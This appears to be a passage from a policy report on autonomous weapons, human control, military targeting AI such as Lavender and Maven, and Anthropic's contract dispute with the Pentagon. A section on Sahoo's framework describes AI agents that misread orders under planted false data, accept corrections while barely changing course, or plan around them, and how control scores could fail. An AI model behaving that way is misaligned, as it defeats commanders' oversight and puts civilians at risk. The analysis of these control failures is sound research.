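The UN General Assembly, which decides by majority vote, adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2024 by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against. The resolution mentioned the two-tier approach and set up consultations in New York, open to every UN member, for May 2025. In November 2025 the Assembly's disarmament committee voted by 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions, to urge the CCW to complete its elements with a view to future negotiations. This time the United States and Israel also voted against. Assembly resolutions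 of this kind are not binding, but the votes show that the deadlock in Geneva comes from a small number of states.

### The case against a treaty

Opponents of a treaty often argue that it would either repeat existing law or forbid attacks that are lawful now. The rules of distinction, proportionality and precaution already apply to every weapon, so an army that uses an autonomous weapon to kill civilians deliberately is already committing a crime.

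Governments disagree about what existing law requires. The United States has said that humanitarian law contains no requirement of human control as such. The British delegation accepted this, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, but replied that people cannot comply with the law unless they can make informed judgements about a weapon and control its effects. If even close allies describe the rule differently, armies will probably apply it differently too. Austria wants a treaty partly to prevent such differences between countries. If the American reading is right, those who prefer to rely on existing law must accept that an army may one day do without human control.

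Landmines are a useful comparison. The duty to distinguish between soldiers and civilians applied to mines long before states wrote a specific rule for them in 1997, but mines still killed farmers years after wars had ended. States added the specific rule because the general duty left each commander to decide whether a minefield was acceptable, and commanders kept approving minefields.

A stronger objection is that autonomy could make war less deadly for civilians. The United States argued in a 2018 paper that automated functions for identifying, tracking and engaging targets let weapons strike military objectives more accurately, with less risk to bystanders. David Deptula, a retired US Air Force general, writes in *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons* that most proposed restrictions are well intentioned but often ill informed, and likely to put additional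 lives at risk.

This argument has some merit. People under fire panic, get tired and take revenge, while a machine can wait for a better view of its target without putting a crew in danger. But accuracy in hitting a target is different from accuracy in choosing one. The Ukrainian drones that hit their targets far more often with automated navigation were steering towards targets that people had picked. Their success is good evidence for automated guidance, which the proposed definition mostly leaves out, but it is little evidence for machines that pick their own targets. An accurate weapon will still hit a bus if it mistakes the bus for a troop carrier. The ICRC's proposal would also keep most of the benefit of autonomy, since armies could still use autonomous weapons against radars, tanks and missiles. A government would have a reason to oppose the ban on targeting people if it had solid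 evidence that such machines recognise surrendering soldiers better than infantry do, but so far the supporters of autonomy have mostly offered predictions.

The hardest objection to answer is that rivals would cheat. A drone that needs an operator's confirmation may differ from one that does not only in a software setting, which an army could change the night before an attack. Armies would be most tempted to do this in the conditions that now exist in Ukraine, where jamming cuts the link between drone and operator. Only drones that do not need confirmation can keep working once the link is cut, so a state that obeyed the treaty might lose battles to one that did not.

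Supporters of a treaty can reply that most arms treaties have survived some cheating, and that a law can change what armies buy, train for and export without being perfectly enforceable. States banned blinding lasers through a CCW protocol in 1995, before any army had used them widely, and the ban has largely held even though lasers are easy to hide. However, blinding lasers were never very important militarily, and autonomous drones may be. I expect a ban on targeting people to hold better than limits on area and duration, because wreckage can preserve a weapon's target profiles but usually not a commander's instructions.

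### A treaty without the major powers

If the talks fail in 2028, the states that want binding rules could negotiate them outside the CCW, as states did to ban anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. In 2006 the CCW's members failed to agree to negotiate a treaty on cluster munitions, so Norway invited willing governments to a separate process, and they adopted a ban in Dublin in 2008. The General Assembly could also start negotiations by majority vote. In 2013 it adopted the Arms Trade Treaty by vote after Iran, North Korea and Syria had blocked consensus.

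A treaty negotiated outside the CCW would not be subject to the veto, so it could include the ICRC's ban on targeting people and the dropped paragraph on manufacturing. It could probably be finished in a year or two. Russia says that moving the subject to another forum would be counterproductive, and Britain considers the CCW uniquely suited to it. One advantage of the CCW is that the United States, Russia and China are all members.

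That advantage is smaller than it sounds, because members of the CCW choose which of its protocols to join and need accept only two. The United States could let a protocol on autonomous weapons through in 2028 and then never ratify it. The CCW can produce a text that the major powers have helped to shape and might follow, but it has to be weak enough for them to accept. States that want stronger rules also have a veto. In 2011 about 50 of them refused a CCW protocol on cluster munitions that the United States, Russia and China supported, because it would have allowed weapons that the 2008 treaty bans. States could block a weak protocol on autonomous weapons in the same way.

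The two separate treaties have a mixed record. More than 160 countries joined the mine ban, stockpiles shrank and the trade almost stopped. The United States did not join but hardly used anti-personnel mines for three decades, which suggests that a treaty can influence a state that has not signed it. In 2024, though, it approved sending such mines to Ukraine. Russia and Ukraine did not join the cluster munitions treaty, and both have used those weapons heavily. Lithuania left that treaty in 2025, and Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have since left the mine ban because they fear a Russian attack.

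Another weakness of a separate treaty on autonomous weapons is that the countries developing them fastest are the most likely to stay out. Mines and cluster munitions were old weapons that many armies could do without, and campaigners could show photographs of the people they had maimed, whereas autonomous weapons are new and their military value is rising. A treaty is unlikely to restrain Russia in a war, but it would bind many European governments and the companies that export from their territory, and it would give people a standard for judging everyone else. It makes sense as a fallback if the CCW produces only a voluntary text, and the threat of it may be useful before then.

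### What would remain outside

Even the strictest of these proposals would not cover most military AI. The Israeli system Lavender marked people as possible targets, but officers approved the strikes and separate weapons carried them out. Such software, including a frontier model that drafts a target list, is probably not an autonomous weapon under the adopted definition, unless lawyers interpret "operating together" as broadly as Sari thinks they could. Governments are discussing these uses in separate UN talks on military AI.

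A CCW protocol would apply in armed conflict, so it would not stop a police force from using an armed robot against a crowd. That gap is one reason the ICRC worries about anti-personnel weapons spreading beyond war. Limits on police use would have to come from national law, as would the domestic ban that Amodei has proposed.

A treaty could also leave sales uncovered. Armenia regretted that the September draft did not address transfers of autonomous weapons, or the risk that they end up with someone other than the buyer. An army could follow every limit on targets, area and duration, then sell its old drones to a government that follows none of them. A rule about which targets a weapon may attack also does not restrict who commands it. A leader planning a coup could use autonomous drones that attack only military vehicles against the vehicles of soldiers who oppose the coup.

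## What does a requirement of human control demand in practice?

Most governments say that people should stay in control of force, and in September the CCW group adopted elements that call for human control and judgment. Governments have not agreed on what an officer must do to exercise them. One army might have an operator watch every weapon in flight, while another might have a commander set limits in the morning and review the results at noon, and both would call this human control.

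### Three formulas

"Meaningful human control" is the most demanding of the common phrases. Bruun and colleagues think it implies constant, analytical decision-making by a person. In 2016, Heather Roff and Richard Moyes, who helped develop the idea for the British campaign group Article 36, divided it into several requirements. The technology must be predictable, the user must have accurate information about the target and its surroundings, someone must be able to intervene in time, and someone must be accountable for the result.

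The United States prefers the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". A 2018 US government paper called "appropriate" a flexible term because the right level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that this judgment requires broad human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but not manual control of it.

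The chair of the CCW group put a compromise phrase, "context-appropriate human control and judgment", into the working text. Bruun and colleagues report that most states liked including both "control" and "judgment" but disagreed about the phrase's legal status. Austria, Pakistan and the ICRC regard control and judgment as implicit requirements of humanitarian law, while the United States regards them as useful guidance for complying with it. India and Israel asked whether the phrase would apply to design, deployment and use alike. Even Australia's coalition partners use three different formulas among them, according to an article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development website.

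The table applies the phrases to a commander who sends a loitering munition to hunt for radar trucks for two hours. No phrase is precise enough to determine every entry, so the entries are plausible readings.

| Stage | Meaningful human control | Context-appropriate control and judgment | Appropriate levels of judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Know the likely targets and surroundings of this attack | Limit targets, area and time as the situation requires | Decide how, when, where and why to use a tested weapon |
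| During | Keep watch, with time and means to stop it | Keep watch near a town, perhaps not over open desert | No general duty to watch |
| After | Answer for the result | Remain responsible within the chain of command | Remain responsible under the law of war |

The difference matters most when an enemy jams the radio link ten minutes after launch. On a strict reading of meaningful human control, the munition should break off its attack because nobody can stop it any more. Under the American formula, it may continue if the commander considered the full two hours of operation before launch. The stricter reading isn't always safer. An operator with blurred video and five seconds to decide may judge worse than a planning staff that had a day and legal advice, although the staff cannot see a school bus that arrives an hour after launch.

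All three formulas keep people responsible, but none by itself requires an army to record what the weapon detected or why it fired. Without such records, an investigator may be unable to tell a bad order from a software fault.

### Directive 3000.09

The American formula comes from the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, which regulates autonomous weapons but does not ban them. The directive's 2023 text, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, requires senior officials to approve most such weapons twice, before formal development and again before troops receive them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The under secretary for research joins them for the first approval, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the second.

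A guided missile does not need these approvals if an operator has selected its target or a specific group of targets, such as "a particular formation of enemy tanks". The munition that searches for radar trucks needs them, because a type of target does not count as a specific group. The quadcopter that can wait for an operator's confirmation or attack by itself also needs them, because the directive covers weapons with both modes. A gun that defends a ship's crew against a salvo of missiles is exempt, as long as it fires only at objects and an operator can stop it.

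The reviewing officials consider the commander's limits on time and area, and they check whether the weapon's design accounts for risks to bystanders. Testing must include an enemy who tries to fool the weapon. Operators must be able to understand the weapon's display and have clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

A substantial change to the algorithms, targets or surroundings requires a new review. This would be awkward for an army that retrains its drones' recognition software every few weeks, as Ukrainian companies do, because someone would have to decide each time whether the change was substantial. That decision might determine whether a drone could fly its next mission.

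Lawyers describe the standard more strictly than the directive does. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* concludes that commanders and operators must in practice be able to understand, intervene in and override a system. But the directive treats weapons with an override that operators can use while the weapon is running as only one kind of autonomous weapon, so it evidently allows weapons without one. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for keeping the ambiguous wording of the 2012 version. It also objected that the directive allows exports, which end the United States' exclusive control of the weapons.

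The directive is internal policy, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". Congress now requires the Pentagon to report any such waiver, according to the Congressional Research Service. It is harder to find out whether programmes follow the rules day to day. In October a congressional watchdog reported that Pentagon projects, including target-recognition weapons, did not always closely follow the department's AI guidelines (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*).

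The rules are also about to change. On June 5 President Trump signed a memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required it to review the text every year (CSIS, *Defining Autonomy*). The deadline passed in early September. Democratic senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary that a rapid rewrite might shorten testing or reduce commanders' ability to exercise judgment. Others, including Tan (2026) in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, think a modest revision is overdue.

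A Senate committee has tried to write the principle of human control into law. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a June draft of the annual defense bill that would require human supervision, a means of stopping each weapon and a fail-safe for manual control. Armed forces would have to record the data and logic behind each choice of target, and log failures and near misses in a central repository. These rules would fill much of the gap in the formulas' requirements for what happens after an attack. The House committee's version leaves more to the Pentagon. The Senate draft would also give more work to the Pentagon's operational test office, whose budget the administration proposed cutting by two-thirds that year.

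### Legal review of new weapons

Under Article 36 of the first additional protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a state that develops or buys a new weapon, or adopts a new "means or method of warfare", must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the protocol, but Directive 3000.09 requires a preliminary legal review before formal development and a full one before fielding.

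Such a review covers the weapon's expected use, not a particular attack. For the radar-hunting munition, lawyers would need test results showing how often it mistakes other vehicles for radar trucks, in both fog and sunshine. They might approve it for deserts and advise against using it near towns, but the commander would still have to judge each launch.

Lawyers find it hard to say when a software change creates a new weapon, and whether a program that only proposes targets is a means or method of warfare. If they review only the missile, it will pass because it accurately hits the coordinates it receives. The program that supplied those coordinates may get no legal review.

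### Nuclear weapons

States have gone furthest in promising human control over nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France each committed to keeping people in charge of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the same principle in November 2024. These are political statements without inspections, and Russia has made no equivalent commitment. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has urged all nuclear-armed states to agree that people, not machines, will make these decisions.

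The Senate committee's draft would make part of this promise American law. According to Liang, it forbids the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". It does not include the ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill. Unlike the draft, the American commitment of 2022 also covered actions critical to informing the president's decision.

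A president who has ten minutes to respond to a warning depends almost entirely on what the warning system reports. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, thought a real attack would involve many more and correctly judged the report a false alarm. A ban on automated launch lets an officer like Petrov intervene, but it cannot ensure that the next one will doubt a false warning.

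### Experiments on automation bias

In a 1999 experiment, the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simulated cockpit, some with an automated aid. When the aid failed to report an event, students who had it noticed the event 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had only the gauges. When the aid made a recommendation that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time.

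In a study published in 2024, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Some received advice from a human analyst or an AI system, which the researchers described as thoroughly tested or not. People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it slightly. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew most. A short training course could therefore make officers more trusting of AI without making them better at spotting its errors.

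Also in 2024, Colin Holbrook and colleagues simulated decisions to kill. Participants briefly saw images marked as enemies or civilians, classified one of them from memory and decided whether to fire a missile, and then heard a robot's opinion, which was random. When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their choice in 58% of cases in one experiment and 67% in another, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%.

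None of these volunteers had an officer's training or responsibility, and the images in the last study were deliberately hard to remember. The effect also isn't universal, since Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc found in 2023 that Dutch civil servants were no more likely to follow an algorithm's advice than a human expert's. Even so, the experiments are good evidence against assuming that an approval step will catch most errors. They support giving the reviewer separate information and enough time to use it. Witnesses warned Congress in September 2026 that AI shortens the time available to intervene, according to Oliverio (2026) in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

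### Lavender in Gaza

The most detailed allegations about hurried approval concern Lavender, which Israel has used in Gaza. In April 2024 the magazine +972 and the Hebrew website Local Call published interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war. An internal check of a sample reportedly found it wrong in about 10% of cases. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each person, mostly to confirm that the target was a man.

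The Israeli army denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to verify each target independently. Both sides accept that the tool exists and that people approved the strikes. They disagree about what the tool contributed and how carefully people checked its output, and the army has not published records that would settle this.

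An officer who spends 20 seconds on each name can approve 1,000 names in under six hours, while checking each for an hour would take 1,000 hours. If 100 of the names are mistakes and the quick check catches a third of them, an assumption roughly in line with the Holbrook experiments, the officer would approve about 67 wrong names and still satisfy any rule that requires only human approval.

### Maven and the school at Minab

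On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a strike destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the city of Minab. The strike killed about 120 children, according to press estimates, and counts of all the dead range from about 150 to more than 170. The school was less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guard naval base, according to Air Force Times. It had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016, and by 2026 it had its own website.

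*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that American officials have confirmed that the Pentagon used the Maven Smart System in the campaign. Maven, built by the software company Palantir, combines data from many sources. Officials said it helped to identify the most important targets and choose weapons for them.

The evidence that the United States hit the school is strong. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that a military investigation had provisionally reached this conclusion, and the newspaper's own analysis of videos and satellite images supported it. The US military has not officially acknowledged responsibility, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026).

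Accounts of the cause rely mostly on unnamed sources, and have changed over time:

- In March officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to be responsible, and that the error was probably human. The sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* agreed.
- In July three sources told CNN that officials had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, for the sake of "expediency". The warnings were built into the Pentagon's own targeting platform, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).
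- The Los Angeles Times reported that an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but that others missed the note and the relevant systems did not exchange data, as The Decoder summarises.
- In September Bloomberg reported that an unreleased Pentagon review listed overreliance on AI among the causes, along with outdated images and staff cuts. This account comes from Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, a partisan newsletter.
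- Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

It is also unclear what Anthropic's model Claude did. The New York Times wrote that Claude worked with Maven to identify points of interest but did not directly create targets, while The Decoder reported that it suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. Members of Congress demanded the findings of the Pentagon's investigation in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but the Pentagon had still not published them by 23 October, according to EconoTimes.

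"Human error" and "overreliance on AI" may describe the same failure. If a database wrongly labels a building as part of a naval base, software that ranks targets from that database will repeat the mistake, and an officer who checks the recommendation against the same database will not find it. A second check is useful only if it draws on information the first did not. Semafor's article points out that reviewers who did not compare new satellite images with old ones had little reason to doubt the target.

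The main legal complaint also concerns outdated intelligence. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued that relying on it showed a failure to take all feasible precautions, which humanitarian law requires with or without AI. EconoTimes reported that a UN mission went further and found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. If CNN's sources are right, the software issued warnings and people overrode them, so a rule that simply required more human control would not have helped. A rule against striking any site that nobody had re-examined within, say, the previous six months might have saved the school, though it would have slowed the campaign.

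US Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World. This could work well if the software compares fresh images of every site, which analysts rarely have time to do. Defenders of such tools can fairly say that people made terrible targeting errors long before AI. Khlaaf and West reject average human performance as a safety standard because AI fails in different and less predictable ways. They are right that a low average error rate is not enough, since an AI system can repeat the same error across a thousand targets in a day. But an army choosing between two targeting methods still has to ask which kills fewer civilians.

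### Why targeting software escapes most rules

Directive 3000.09 does not apply to systems that "are not weapon systems". It covers weapons that alert their operators to possible targets, such as a missile launcher with this function, but probably not a separate planning program that sends the same alerts to the same launcher. The treaty texts have a similar gap for such programs, because a person approves each attack.

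CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes to treat the software that links sensors, decisions and weapons as a weapon system in its own right. That would bring Maven under the directive's testing and review. It is hard to decide how much software such a definition should cover, as it is with the broad definition that Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose. A narrower rule could cover any software that nominates a person or place for attack, and require a measured error rate, a date for each piece of intelligence and a record of who checked what.

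Governments have discussed these systems separately from autonomous weapons, and much less thoroughly. Bruun and colleagues report that 31 states replied when Guterres asked in 2025 for views on military AI other than autonomous weapons, compared with 73 for a similar request on autonomous weapons. Many of the states that replied were most concerned about AI that supports decisions to use force. Guterres recommended a dedicated process open to all states, but the General Assembly instead agreed to informal exchanges in Geneva, whose only task was to share perspectives on his report.

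The other main forum is a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea started in 2023. The summits have produced voluntary principles on human responsibility, testing and training, but support has weakened. About 60 countries endorsed the 2024 document, including the United States but not China. At the third summit, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of 85 countries signed, not including the United States or China. A separate American-led declaration on military AI had 58 supporters by late 2024. These documents are not binding, so they could not have required anyone to re-examine the site in Minab.

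### AI agents that absorb orders

Maven recommends actions for people to take, but armies are also buying AI agents, which make plans and carry them out through other software. Sahoo (2026) argues in *The Controllability Trap* that agents create ways of losing control that older automation did not have. Unlike a drone that follows fixed waypoints, an agent that receives orders in ordinary language can misunderstand them. It can also accept a correction and then plan around it.

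Sahoo describes six such failures and proposes a measure for each:

| How control fails | Proposed measure |
|---|---|
| The agent interprets an order differently from the officer, perhaps because an enemy planted false information | Match between intended and actual interpretation in tests |
| The agent accepts a correction but barely changes its behaviour | Actual change divided by the change ordered |
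| The agent trusts its own evidence over the officer's assessment | Largest gap between their levels of confidence |
| Many small actions add up to something nobody can undo | A budget that each irreversible action uses up |
| The officer loses track of what the agent is doing | Time since the last confirmed status report |
| One agent's odd behaviour makes others defensive, and the group stops responding | Share of agents that still respond and behave coherently |

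A program converts these into scores from 0 to 1, and the lowest becomes the Control Quality Score. Above 0.8 the mission continues normally. Below 0.6 agents may take only reversible actions, below 0.4 they need explicit permission for each action, and below 0.2 they switch to a preset safe behaviour. The limits operate outside the agent, so the agent's reasoning cannot override them. Sahoo would also let commanders reset an agent's beliefs and trace which sources had misled it.

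Sahoo illustrates the scheme with an invented mission in which eight drones watch a river crossing. After 23 minutes, an enemy feeds them false sensor data about a valuable target. Three drones accept the data, and the score falls from 0.92 to 0.64. The commander tells the drones to ignore the target. One acknowledges the order but moves only 40% of its sensor time away from the target. When the score reaches 0.58, the system restricts the whole group. Resetting that drone's beliefs raises the score to 0.71, and by minute 45 it is 0.86.

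Sahoo's numbers are not quite consistent. The stubborn drone made 40% of the change the commander ordered, which Sahoo divides by a target of 0.6 to get 0.67. But at the start of the mission, a ratio of 0.92 was scored as 0.92, which implies a target of 1. With a target of 1 throughout, the group's score would have fallen to 0.40, on the border of the level where every action needs permission. The final score of 0.86 is also impossible unless the commander enlarged the budget for irreversible actions, because the overall score cannot exceed its lowest component. The component for irreversible actions was 0.71 after the reset, and it can only fall as the drones use up their budget. These errors are easy to fix, but they show how much the score depends on settings that a procurement office would choose.

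The budget for irreversible actions is the most convincing remedy. It doesn't depend on knowing what the agent believes, and a commander can understand it without training in AI. The required status reports are more troublesome. A drone that misses one must limit itself to reversible actions, so an enemy could disarm the whole group by jamming its radios, and armies want autonomy largely so that drones can keep working through jamming.

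A deeper problem is that the score partly measures agreement. An officer who accepts everything the agent proposes would produce no gap in confidence and no failed corrections, so automation bias would look like excellent control. At Minab, the score would have fallen if the agent had kept identifying the site as a school while its officers believed it was a naval base. Sahoo requires agents to flag such disagreements and show their evidence, which might have helped. The framework would still need a seventh measure, of how often officers reject the agent's proposals and how often those rejections turn out to be right.

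## Can AI companies limit military use by contract?

A company that sells a general-purpose model to an army can limit the model's use by contract. Anthropic let the US military use its Claude models for intelligence analysis and offensive hacking, but not for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop both limits, and declared the company a security risk when it refused. Two courts have since disagreed about whether the government acted lawfully.

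### The ultimatum

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). While the two limits applied, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance and, in July 2025, signed an agreement with it worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to allow Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two limits.

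Amodei thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be very grave. Better models could remove that objection. He objected to surveillance because he thought AI made things possible that existing law was not written to address, and only a change in the law would remove that objection.

On 9 January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon AI contract. He met Amodei on 24 February, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because compelling Anthropic to supply Claude implies that the military needs a product the designation would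 treat as too dangerous to use.

Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. Hegseth also barred the military's contractors, suppliers and partners from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. In the first week of March he formally designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws. The Pentagon reportedly still used Claude in the war on Iran, which began the day after the announcements, so it evidently could not replace the model immediately.

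### What a supplier can see and stop

Suppose an analyst on a classified network gives Claude the phone and purchase records of 10,000 Americans and asks who is likely to join a protest. Claude might refuse because of its training. If it doesn't, a separate program called a classifier might recognise the request and block it. If neither happens, the contract still forbids the request, but somebody has to notice the breach.

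Claude Gov, the version of Claude for national security customers, has no classifier that can block anything. Its monitoring software gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores or the prompts. Anthropic also cannot alter or shut down a model that the Pentagon or a contractor has installed. The California court therefore called the usage policy "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic would probably learn about the analyst only from a contractor, a whistleblower or a journalist. It could then complain, go to court or decline to supply the next version.

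Restrictions that a developer trains into a model work even if the developer has no access to the customer's network. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. But training is a clumsy way to limit use. For example, a model that ranks vehicles in a satellite picture cannot detect whether an officer will check the ranking or a missile battery will act on it.

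Two episodes made the Pentagon doubt that Anthropic would stay out of operations. Under Secretary Emil Michael said that in a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits. Later, an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation. Media reports identified the operation as the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use, and the California court found no sign that the company had tried to stop it.

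The Pentagon's complaint about the phone calls was fair, because a commander in the middle of an attack cannot wait for a company to answer. That was a good reason to negotiate clearer exceptions or choose another supplier, but it is much weaker evidence that Anthropic would sabotage its own product.

### Two laws and two rulings

The law that created each designation sent Anthropic's challenge to a different court, and the laws define the risk differently.

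| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, on military procurement | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the Pentagon, 2-1, 25 September |
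| Why the government acted, according to the court | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |

In California, Judge Rita Lin relied heavily on the government's own words. In the memorandum justifying the designation, Michael wrote that the risk had increased partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael wrote to Amodei about a new contract that "we are very close here". During the case, the government dropped its claim that Anthropic might interfere with a running model and argued instead that it might poison a later version. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin found that the government had violated Anthropic's rights to free speech and due process, but left the Pentagon free to buy from someone else.

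The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) reached the opposite result. Earlier, in April, the court had declined to suspend the designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed financial harm to one company against judges managing how the Pentagon obtains AI "during an active military conflict".

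In the September ruling, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that a supplier can "manipulate" its product even with good intentions, because the test was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". He accepted that Anthropic might have no remote off switch. But he said that it shapes every new version through training, and Bot Mutiny quotes him as saying that the Pentagon cannot rely forever on old versions "trapped in amber".

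Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, read "manipulate" in light of nearby words such as "sabotage" and concluded that the law covers deceptive acts, not a contractor's open enforcement of its terms. The text gives the majority some support, because Congress attached the word "maliciously" to only one of the verbs in the definition. But the majority's reading covers many suppliers, since most software companies limit what their customers may do. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, warns that honest licence terms could now count as a security threat.

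On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not answered by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree. Morse cited three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

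For now, both rulings apply. The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, but it cannot stop those contractors from using Claude for other customers. Civilian agencies cannot enforce Trump's order against Anthropic.

### What other developers accepted

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon on the day of Hegseth's announcement. It published part of the contract in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) and argued that Anthropic should not be designated a risk. In late April, Google extended its contract to classified networks. Tom's Hardware reports that Elon Musk's xAI has also granted broad classified access, and that the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, wants to avoid depending on a single vendor.

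| | Anthropic's terms, which the Pentagon rejected | OpenAI | Google, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| General permission | Most national security work | "All lawful purposes" | "Any lawful government purpose" |
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | Not where law or policy requires human control | Not "without appropriate human oversight and control" |
| Surveillance of Americans | No mass surveillance | No deliberate domestic surveillance | No mass surveillance, perhaps with the same exception |
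| Safety filters | Monitoring that Anthropic cannot see | OpenAI runs them | Google adjusts them on request |

OpenAI's weapons clause bars the Pentagon from letting a model "independently direct" autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 does not require an operator to approve each target, so a weapon that attacks without that approval could satisfy the clause if it passed the Pentagon's reviews.

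OpenAI relies more on how it delivers the model. It runs the model in the cloud and does not install it on drones or other devices, and it believes this rules out fully autonomous weapons. That argument is convincing for a drone that has to keep working when an enemy jams its radio, but less so for a missile battery with a good connection, which could receive targets from a model in a data centre. Running the model in the cloud also does not stop it from drafting a target list for officers to approve.

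The limits on surveillance are stricter. On 2 March, days after the deal, OpenAI and the Pentagon added language against deliberately tracking Americans, including with personal data bought from companies. Intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement. The word "deliberate" still leaves open to dispute whether the language covers Americans whose messages turn up in a search aimed at foreigners.

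OpenAI also says that its contract refers to laws and policies as they stood when it was made, so later changes cannot loosen it. The published text supports this for weapons testing, where it cites the directive dated 25 January 2023. The sentence about human control has no date, so the Pentagon's upcoming rewrite of the directive could loosen that requirement.

OpenAI has more power to enforce its terms than Anthropic had. It runs its own classifiers, can update them, and has engineers with security clearances working alongside the government. In principle, it could block a request during an operation, which Anthropic could not do with Claude Gov. The Pentagon accepted this arrangement, so its objection to Anthropic cannot have been only about a supplier's technical control over its model.

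Google appears to have accepted the weakest position. 9to5Google reports that its contract requires it to help change safety settings and filters at the government's request, and gives it no right "to control or veto" lawful operational decisions. The full terms are classified, according to Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal*, so this account depends on leaks. But Bloomberg reported that in February, after an internal ethics review, Google left a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms.

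### Who should set the limits?

Supporters of supplier limits say that contracts can restrict military uses that legislators have not addressed. General AI laws and the treaty under discussion in Geneva would do little to restrict a model that drafts target lists, but a contract can do so today. Developers also know how their models fail, and may spot a dangerous use before legislators do.

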